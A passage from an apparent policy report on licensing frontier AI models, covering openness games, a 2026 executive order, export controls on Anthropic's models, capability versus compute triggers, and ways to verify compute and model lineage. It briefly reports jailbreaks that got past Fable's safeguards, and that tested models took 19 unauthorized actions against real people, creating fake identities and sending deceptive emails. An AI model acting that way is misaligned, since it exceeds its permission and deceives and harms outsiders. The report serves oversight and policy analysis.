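| Generalist's share, δ | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Final performance | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Generalist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
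| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

The share of 0.97 applies only to the part of the model's value that remains closed, so the generalist receives about 39 percent of revenue. The specialist does much better because it can improve the model cheaply.

The companies couldn't reach this result on their own. Once the specialist agrees to a share of 0.97, the generalist can earn about 0.09 by keeping the model closed but only 0.058 by opening it, so the specialist has no reason to trust a promise to open it. A penalty of 0.05 reduces the payoff from staying closed to about 0.04, which makes the promise believable.

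When the original model is strong, an openness rule can at most transfer money from the generalist to the specialist. With α0 at 1, each company earns about 0.49 without a rule. A stricter definition of openness that the generalist still chooses to meet improves the final product and raises the specialist's payoff, but lowers the generalist's. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Meta's Llama models, which outsiders adapted into models such as Vicuna and Alpaca while Meta gave up licensing revenue. But Meta chose to publish Llama, so the comparison shows who benefits from openness, not how a developer responds to a penalty.

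The rule does only harm when the penalty is too low for the openness required, because the generalist then keeps its model closed and pays the penalty. Both companies are worse off, the model is no more open, and the regulator has spent money on enforcement. If both the penalty and the required openness are very high, the generalist withdraws its model, leaving the specialist with nothing to adapt.

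Licensing proposals aim at the strongest models. In the game, these models can produce a transfer or a loss but no mutual gain. Qiu and colleagues found some evidence that performance is linked to openness. Among the 15 models they compared, better ones tended to have more closed components, ranging from none in Pythia, an early research model, to 92 percent in Google's Gemini. But the game has only one generalist, so it leaves out competition between generalists. Competition may lead developers to publish strong models anyway, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

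### What the openness game leaves out

The worked example holds the revenue shares fixed, although the full game lets the companies renegotiate them. The game also leaves out safety risk, which is a more serious limit for licensing. Openness and performance generally count as good in the game, so an outcome in which both companies gain could still harm everyone else. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider such risks.

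The penalty also represents a regulatory cost, which a company can pay and then carry on, but a company can't pay to overturn the refusal of a license. If open models were exempt from licensing, the chance of refusal would be a reason to publish, and developers with the most dangerous models would have the strongest reason to do so. In the earlier example with θ at 0.25, the generalist earns 0.49 from a closed model and 0.14 from an open one. If an application costs 0.1 and a refused model can't be released in any form, the generalist does better to publish without applying if it thinks the chance of refusal is above about 50 percent.

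### When weak safety rules backfire

An exemption for the original developer can also leave the company that adapts the model with all the duties. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this situation as a similar game about safety. The original developer first brings the model to some level of safety, and the adapting company can then raise that level. Revenue rises with the final level, but each company's costs grow with the square of its own contribution.

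In the simplest example, with no regulation and an equal split of revenue, the generalist raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each earns 0.1875. The regulator then requires the specialist alone to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the level the companies had already reached. Safety falls to 0.49 because the generalist knows that the specialist must meet the standard, so it no longer needs to invest as much to get a safe product. The generalist also negotiates about 88 percent of the revenue and nearly doubles its payoff to 0.37, which leaves the specialist with a payoff of zero.

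The same equations can produce a larger fall than the one from 0.50 to 0.49. If the companies still split revenue equally and the standard is 0.38, the generalist invests nothing in safety, and the final safety level is 0.38. A standard of 0.50 or higher can't backfire in this example, because the specialist has to reach at least the level the companies would have chosen without a standard.

Standards for both companies can work much better. When the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25. Without the rule, each would be tempted to invest less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak enough standard for the specialist alone can backfire in any game of this type where both companies get some of the revenue. They also find this effect in simulations of 49,686 games in which the companies invested in performance as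 well as safety.

A licensing law could create these conditions if it exempted a base model that is open or below the compute threshold, while a separate law set a weak standard for companies that adapt it. But the result assumes that customers are willing to pay for safety and that the specialist can add the safety the generalist left out. A hospital software company might be able to make a chatbot's medical advice more reliable, but it can't stop someone else from using the original weights to plan an attack.

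AI companies sometimes ask for regulation, and they may do so to keep out competitors, as critics of licensing suspect. They may instead want a rule that binds both them and their business partners, so that the partners keep their promises. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 is consistent with either motive.

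## Capability tests and developer spending as rival triggers

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a US government license to offer its two newest models to foreigners. The reason was officials' concern about what the models could do, especially how well they could hack, rather than training compute or open release. Commentators now describe the federal government's reviews of new models as licensing in practice, although no statute creates such a license. These reviews are a trial of the capability trigger that Altman told the Senate in 2023 he preferred to a compute threshold. Another alternative is to regulate developers based on how much they spend on research, regardless of which models they make.

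### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

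Designation creates no legal duty. Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of early access, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model next. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit the partners' head start, so a developer and the government could agree to keep a model from the public indefinitely.

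Officials originally planned a 90-day period. Because the leading companies are so close together, a developer is much less likely to lose its lead during a 30-day review.

The order's section on frontier models ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. That statement limits what officials can do under the section, but not their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

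A developer can withhold its model from the program but can't avoid designation, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses more on gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review could be too short to reveal a danger. The order also relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the testing will get.

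### The export letter and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

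In the letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrower problem. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

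The two accounts are compatible, since a jailbreak matters more if officials expect a foreign intelligence service to use it. But Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, and the government published no test results that would let outsiders judge. Lutnick also acted seven weeks before the order's classified benchmark was due. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

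The government then lifted the license requirement in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a June 26 letter let listed organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Lutnick had decided that suitable safeguards were in place, and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30.

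Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that the government had requested the limited release and knew who the partners were. Altman called it "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, news came that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

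Anthropic was legally required to get permission unless a court ruled otherwise. OpenAI could legally refuse, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The threshold for covered models is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

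People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Openness therefore affects this trigger, because publishing a model's weights takes it outside the framework. This could give developers a reason to publish, but may not in practice. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some open developers fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

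During the 30-day review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Most release licenses would not cover employees' use of a model before release. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, and employees may have used a model for months by then.

The standard for "state-of-the-art" also rises as models improve. If the framework applies the term literally, a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 will no longer be covered once enough rivals overtake it, even though it will be just as useful to an attacker.

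Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit over the framework's secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had asked for it to be published. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner listed open questions about it, including which models it covers.

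In the meantime the White House negotiated another voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Even if they keep the promise, they won't have to wait for the auditors' approval before releasing a model.

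### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House maintains the framework is voluntary. One official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three leading laboratories. The official also said the government had no obligation to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step created one. It sees the export letter as an implicit threat that makes every later request hard to refuse. It also worries about favoritism, since a president could delay one company's model while letting a rival release a similar one. Conservatives and libertarians have made similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more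 arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach.

Another complaint is that developers don't know how to satisfy the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration doesn't know which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. When OpenAI waited for approval of GPT-5.6, it had no published conditions, deadline or route of appeal, all of which a statutory license would normally provide.

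The critics are right about June and early July, when one company needed a license and another behaved as if it did. The period since August is harder to judge, because nobody can be sure how voluntary the framework is until a leading developer openly refuses to take part. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, but an 18-day interruption is too short to test this.

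Critics who agree that this is licensing still disagree about what should replace it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory system could use the benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous. Biden's order required reports on models chosen mainly by their training compute, while Trump's order chooses models by capability but requires nothing.

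### Who could block a release

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reported that, under the bill, the government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could then challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

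Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This power would be close to licensing if the secretary could block a model until satisfied with the proof, but would create only a reporting duty if the secretary could do no more than ask for it.

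In its June statement, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. In October, The Next Web reported on a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under that bill, the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk in order to stop it.

| Rule or proposal | Who could stop a release | On what showing |
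|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | None, since taking part is voluntary |
| Export letter of June 2026 | Commerce secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Senate draft | The government, with a right to challenge it in court | That the model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A formal finding, after a verifier reports imminent catastrophic risk |

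The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill differ mainly in who has to go to court. Under the draft, a blocked model would probably stay off the market while the developer sued. Under Anthropic's bill, the model could stay on sale while the government tried to convince a judge. If the developer published the weights in the meantime, a ruling against the developer would achieve very little. A rule that requires the government to go to court first therefore needs either an emergency procedure or a notice period before weights are published.

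The standard of proof matters just as much. Testers may find that a model can write working exploits for hospital software but be unable to show that anyone is about to use them. An official could reasonably call that model unsafe, but a judge might not accept that catastrophe was imminent. None of these designs is strictly a license, because each lets a developer release its model unless officials act.

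A mandatory test without a blocking power would be weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one proposal under which CAISI, the federal testing center, would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

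None of this had become law by early December. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the Senate negotiations had stalled. Soon afterwards, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). ARI and other advocacy groups had written to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, but not for a license.

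### Capability tests compared with compute

A capability test measures something much closer to what legislators fear than training compute does. It would treat Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 much alike, despite the large gap in their training compute. A capability threshold also doesn't need lowering each time developers find a way to train equally capable models with less compute.

Compute has a clear advantage over capability tests in timing, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can test a model only once it exists. Testers could examine a partly trained model and extrapolate, but they could miss abilities that improve suddenly. A capability trigger therefore suits a license to release a model, or to keep using one internally, much better than a license to train.

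Test scores also vary by chance. Suppose a model is designated if it solves at least 60 of 100 randomly chosen hacking tasks. A model that would solve 55 percent of all such tasks has about an 18 percent chance of being designated anyway. With 1,000 tasks and the same 60 percent threshold, the chance falls below 0.1 percent, but a test that large would be expensive because each task needs a realistic computer system for the model to attack.

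Testers can also miss a rare but dangerous ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended system in 2 percent of its attempts, testers who let it try 20 times have about a 67 percent chance of seeing no success. An attacker who let it try 200 times would have a 98 percent chance of getting in at least once. The result also depends on the tools testers give the model and how hard they work to get around its safeguards. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, government testers and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Someone still found another way past them soon after release, though Anthropic believed the harm was small.

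A capability test can detect only the dangers it covers. The order's benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen might stay below the benchmark's threshold if it were poor at hacking. A compute threshold would cover that model if its training run was large enough, regardless of what it had learned. The reported framework refers to national security risks more broadly, and officials could add biological tests, but someone would have to anticipate each danger before a test could be added for it.

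There is some justification for keeping capability tests secret. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train a model to fail or refuse them, and criminals could read them. But a developer can't plan around a classified threshold or check whether the NSA made a mistake. An agency could publish the abilities it tests and the score that triggers licensing while keeping the tasks secret, much as universities publish a syllabus and a pass mark but not the exam questions. A cleared outside expert could then re-examine disputed results. A compute threshold needs no such arrangement because anyone can read it and a developer can calculate how much compute it has used.

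Testing a model's capabilities can cause harm, unlike counting the operations used to train it. Nolan reported that during cyber evaluations in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The tester, Britain's AISI, had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. A model from Meta also broke into another company's systems after a contractor misconfigured a test. Any agency that licenses models by capability would need secure facilities for testing, as would a company that tests its own models for a license application.

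An agency also has to know which models to test. Under the executive order, that depends on developers coming forward. Using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest, would give the agency a list but miss dangerous models that take little compute to train. The agency could catch some of these by also testing smaller models that score unusually well on public benchmarks.

### Regulating developers by research spending

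In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI rules should apply to the companies that do the most advanced development, rather than to individual models. They consider a company's spending on AI research and development a suitable way to identify those companies.

Supporters of a developer-spending trigger argue that a rule that examines one finished model at a time may miss dangers that come from how a company works. A company can lose its model weights to thieves, let an unreleased model run unsupervised on its own computers, or ignore warnings from its staff. A model trigger also becomes outdated when developers change how they build models, for instance by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, whereas a company that spends billions of dollars on AI research will probably remain important whichever method it uses.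 Financial regulators similarly supervise a whole bank as well as its individual loans.

Spending also has practical advantages as a trigger. Companies already keep accounts, and auditors check them. A high spending threshold leaves out universities and small firms, including a start-up that fine-tunes a very large open model. Measuring spending also avoids most arguments about whether synthetic data or a teacher model belongs in the compute count, since the developer pays for both.

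The FRONTIER Act uses spending to sort developers that have already passed a compute threshold. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) counts money "paid or incurred" for AI development, regardless of its accounting or tax treatment. A company therefore can't lower its total by spreading the cost of chips over several years, but it would still have to decide how much of its spending was for development. If it buys a $10 billion cluster and uses 30 percent of it for training and the rest to serve customers, $3 billion would seem to count. Usually, though, only the company will know the true split.

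The most serious objection to a spending trigger is that a company can build a dangerous model without spending enough to need a license. If licensing applied to developers that had spent $1 billion over 36 months, the period in the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory that spent a steady $330 million a year would never need a license. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, one year's budget could pay for the computing in four such training runs. A newcomer that raised several billion dollars could also finish a model before its past spending reached the threshold, unless the law counted planned spending.

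A spending trigger can also be over-inclusive. A carmaker may spend billions of dollars on self-driving software that has no use in hacking or biology. Legislators could exclude such companies by also requiring a large general-purpose model, but that would bring back a compute or capability trigger. Wages and chip prices also differ between countries, so the same research could count as frontier development in California but not in China. An American regulator would also struggle to check a Chinese developer's accounts.

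A spending trigger suits a license for the company better than a license for each model. An agency could require a large developer to show that it has good security, competent testers and a procedure for stopping unsafe work, and then supervise it continuously. The company wouldn't have to apply again for each update. But good management doesn't guarantee a safe model, so legislators who worry about a particular ability would still need to require a test for it before release.

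### Legal limits on a license

The president cannot create a general AI license by executive order alone. Just Security points out that Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute for such a scheme, and that courts would quickly block one that lacked a plausible legal basis. The Supreme Court has also become stricter about agencies relying on old statutes for new powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim power over a question of great economic and political importance. A licensing requirement for the whole AI industry would almost certainly raise such a question.

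The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department a narrower power to require licenses. The department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

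The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users from specified countries but applied the restriction to all foreigners. He also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Even if that power covers AI models, the government still has to show that letting someone chat with a model counts as exporting it.

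The regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Fable's users send questions and get answers but never see the weights. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't amount to a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could reply that access allows distillation, because a foreign company can ask a model enough questions to train a copy. The rules for ordinary software count against this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations still don't treat showing that version to a foreigner as an export of this kind. Handing over the weights themselves, however, probably does count as a release of technology.

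Export law may also treat open models more leniently than closed ones. The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and according to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exception for Fable. A developer that has posted its weights for anyone to download seems to have an even better claim. In May 2025, the department rescinded a rule to control some model weights.

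A legal technology company sued over the letter on June 23, but the government withdrew the restriction a week later, so the courts may never decide these questions. Even winning the case wouldn't have given the government a general licensing power, because export controls restrict foreign access. The letter stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

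Congress could provide the missing authority, but any licensing requirement would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected expression and that an export licensing scheme for it was unconstitutional. The opinion isn't binding, because the court later withdrew it to rehear the case. It also concerned code that people write and read, whereas model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way, and judges might see them as closer to a machine.

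The constitutional risk is probably greatest for a license to publish weights, because publication looks more like speech than selling access does. But customers of a closed model could also argue they have a right to receive its answers. A statute would be easier to defend if it concerned what a model can do, such as break into computers, rather than the opinions it expresses. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release, which would be much harder to defend.

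In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to prevent a showing, and carry the burden of proof. If courts treated AI models the same way, Anthropic's bill, which requires going to court first, would be legally safer than the Senate draft, and a license that an agency could delay indefinitely would probably be struck down.

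## How a regulator could verify compute and component claims

The compute rules now in force rely on figures that developers calculate themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found no independent technical way to check whether a reported figure was accurate or whether a developer had left out a training run. Claims about components get even less scrutiny. Cursor's use of Kimi, for instance, became public only because an outsider noticed it.

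A developer could understate the compute of a model it has declared, or hide a training run altogether. A licensing requirement gives it more reason to do either than a reporting duty does. Penalties can deter this if developers face a real risk of getting caught. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million. If lying let it avoid the $20 million license cost in the earlier example, it would save money on average only if the chance of getting caught was below about 7 percent.

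### Comparing the developer's own estimates

The easiest way to check a compute claim is to compare the developer's estimate based on parameters with its estimate based on hardware. The EU also requires developers to document training time and energy use, and Erben and colleagues suggest using these figures for another estimate.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts of power with about 10,000 H100 chips, or one kilowatt per chip. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and 70 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. A developer that used that much electricity for training but reported only 10^25 operations would need to explain the discrepancy.

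Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of noncompliance, but they note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2. Comparing estimates would expose a developer that reported a tenth of its compute. It probably wouldn't expose one that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations but reported 9 × 10^25, which is below a licensing threshold of 10^26. It also wouldn't catch a developer that falsified all its inputs consistently.

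A license to train is also hard to verify because the agency has to check a plan. According to Erben and colleagues, developers typically have a rough design one to three months before training, run small-scale experiments two to six weeks before, and commit the chips in the last two weeks. If a review takes three months, the developer has to apply before its plans are settled. The agency could license a maximum amount of compute and compare it with actual use afterwards.

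### Checks that don't depend on the developer's word

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no basic research.

| Check | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now with cooperative customers, otherwise near-term |
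| On-site inspection | What equipment a data center contains | Deployable now |
| Customer identity checks | Who is behind a large cloud account | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Chip location tracking | Where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research |
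| Proof of training | Whether a declared run produced a given model | Needs research |

These ratings come from one author's review of the literature, and where sources disagreed, the author took the more cautious view. They cover only the technology, so a check can be deployable now even if no government requires it.

### Cloud records and customer checks

For billing and maintenance, cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. An agency could use the hardware method to turn these records into an upper limit on the customer's training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to issue warnings when a customer reaches a set fraction of a threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and the fraction were half, the warning would come at about 35 million H100-hours. The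 cloud company would not have to look at the customer's data or code.

A regulator can't tell from chip-hours whether a customer was training a model or running one for its users. Software that classifies jobs by their power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, many of its alarms will be false if training is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 large jobs are training runs and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job. It will find 475 of the training runs and wrongly flag 475 other jobs, so half of its alarms will be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works on customers who try to evade it.

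Cloud records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google. Geography is another problem for the Commission because, as Erben and colleagues report, about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments' help or voluntary cooperation. They suggest encouraging developers to request cloud data as proof of compliance. A licensing agency could go further and refuse to consider an application without a statement from the cloud company. This requirement would work even if the cloud company was abroad.

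Such a condition does not affect a developer that never applies for a license. To find undeclared runs, an agency could require cloud companies to verify who their largest customers are, who owns them and what they want the computing for, much as banks do with account holders. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required such checks on foreign customers. One company can easily do these checks alone, but they work much better if companies compare records. Erben and colleagues also discuss protection for whistleblowers, who may be the best source on a hidden run because a company's engineers know how many chips the run used.

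### Chip registries

A registry would track each advanced AI chip from the factory to its owner, including chips in private data centers that no cloud company's records cover. A registry is feasible largely because few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

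Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. If the chips in this last group are about as fast as H100s, 3 percent of them could perform 10^26 operations in a month.

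A chip registry mainly helps an agency identify whom to ask, because owning chips doesn't mean having trained a model. Location tracking would also show where the chips are. A chip would respond to coded signals from trusted servers, and the delay in its response would put an upper limit on its distance from each server, because no signal travels faster than light. One estimate puts the cost of the server network below $1 million over several years. Location tracking could help enforce export controls, but it wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

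Satellites can find some data centers that owners haven't declared. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for sites above 10 megawatts but harder for smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, about a month for 10^25, and three days for the 10^24 at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training. A high threshold is therefore much easier to police than a low one. Training spread over many small sites would weaken all of these compute checks, as Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026).

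### Hardware that reports its own use

If chips counted their own operations, the agency would not have to estimate utilization. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's low-level software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them suitable for domestic rules where companies cooperate. For distrustful governments, it prefers a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that monitors all data entering and leaving the AI chip.

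Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop such metering, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. An agency that ordered meters today would therefore wait 5.5 to 8 years. The meters wouldn't have to be tamper-proof. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares them to nuclear safeguards, which aim to ensure that tampering leaves evidence.

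A meter, however accurate, couldn't show which operations count toward the legal total. Proof-of-training schemes are meant to link the computation to a particular model. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and logs the data used between them. An inspector then repeats a few stretches of training and checks that the weights change as recorded. The earliest copy could also reveal open-source reliance by showing whether the developer started from random numbers or from someone else's model. Researchers still need to make such schemes secure and efficient enough for large runs.

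### What records say about a model's origins

To check a claim about components, an agency would need to know which version of which published weights the developer started from, where the added data came from, and whether another model generated any of it. These facts bear on safety. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to break a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models do. An examiner who knows the base model therefore knows which weaknesses to look for first.

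Model cards, the pages that developers publish to describe their models, are a poor source for verifying compute and component claims. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the models and data behind each release. They concede that developers might disclose selectively and that documentation can get lost as people modify and republish a model.

Hugging Face has an optional field for naming a model's parent, the model it was built from, but nobody verifies the entries. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60 percent of the site's models document no parent. Some of these may have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but the record doesn't show which.

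A government registry could require developers to give better information about compute and components. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes national registries for frontier models, with entries for training compute, the amount and origin of training data, and whether the model is open source. Developers would have to register before deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year, but they wouldn't need a license. Companies that use frontier models would have to check that those models were registered, which would make it harder for a developer to sell an unregistered one. The proposal's summary list has no separate entry for the base model. A licensing agency would want one, and would still have to check that developers filled it in truthfully.

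### Testing ancestry from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, whereas two models trained independently have unrelated weights even if their designs are identical. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how similar they are. A compressed copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool takes around two minutes and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that would take about 15 gigabytes to download.

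On a benchmark of real models, modelDNA identified the correct parent in all 13 cases and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. These samples are small. Even if the comparisons were independent, a test with a true false-match rate of nearly 3 percent would make no false matches in 107 comparisons about one time in 20. An agency that used such a test to screen 1,000 honest developers would wrongly suspect nearly 30 of them. The true rate of finding parents could similarly be as low as about 80 percent.

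modelDNA also failed to match a model whose makers had extended it from 32 layers to 48, and deliberate changes to the weights can defeat some of its measurements. It correctly matched the benchmark's two models with extended pre-training, but it is uncertain whether it could match a model after very heavy further training. Cursor, for example, used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on Kimi.

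The Commission's compute count depends on which models a developer merged, and weight samples can help identify them. For a merge of three models in published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 percent, the modelDNA tool estimated 37, 35 and 29 percent. However, the examiner had to supply a list of possible parent models, and the evidence wasn't strong enough for the tool to certify that the model was a merge.

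A dispute in July 2025 shows why a neutral examiner would be useful. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whereas unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which presents another weight test, warns that a score alone doesn't prove a model's origin and that examiners should combine it with release records and human review.

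Weight tests require access to the weights, which closed developers keep secret. *Stemma* (2026) instead compares patterns in the choices models make when answering questions. That would let an agency investigate a model it can reach only through a public service, though prompts and settings can also change a model's answers.

### Detecting distillation

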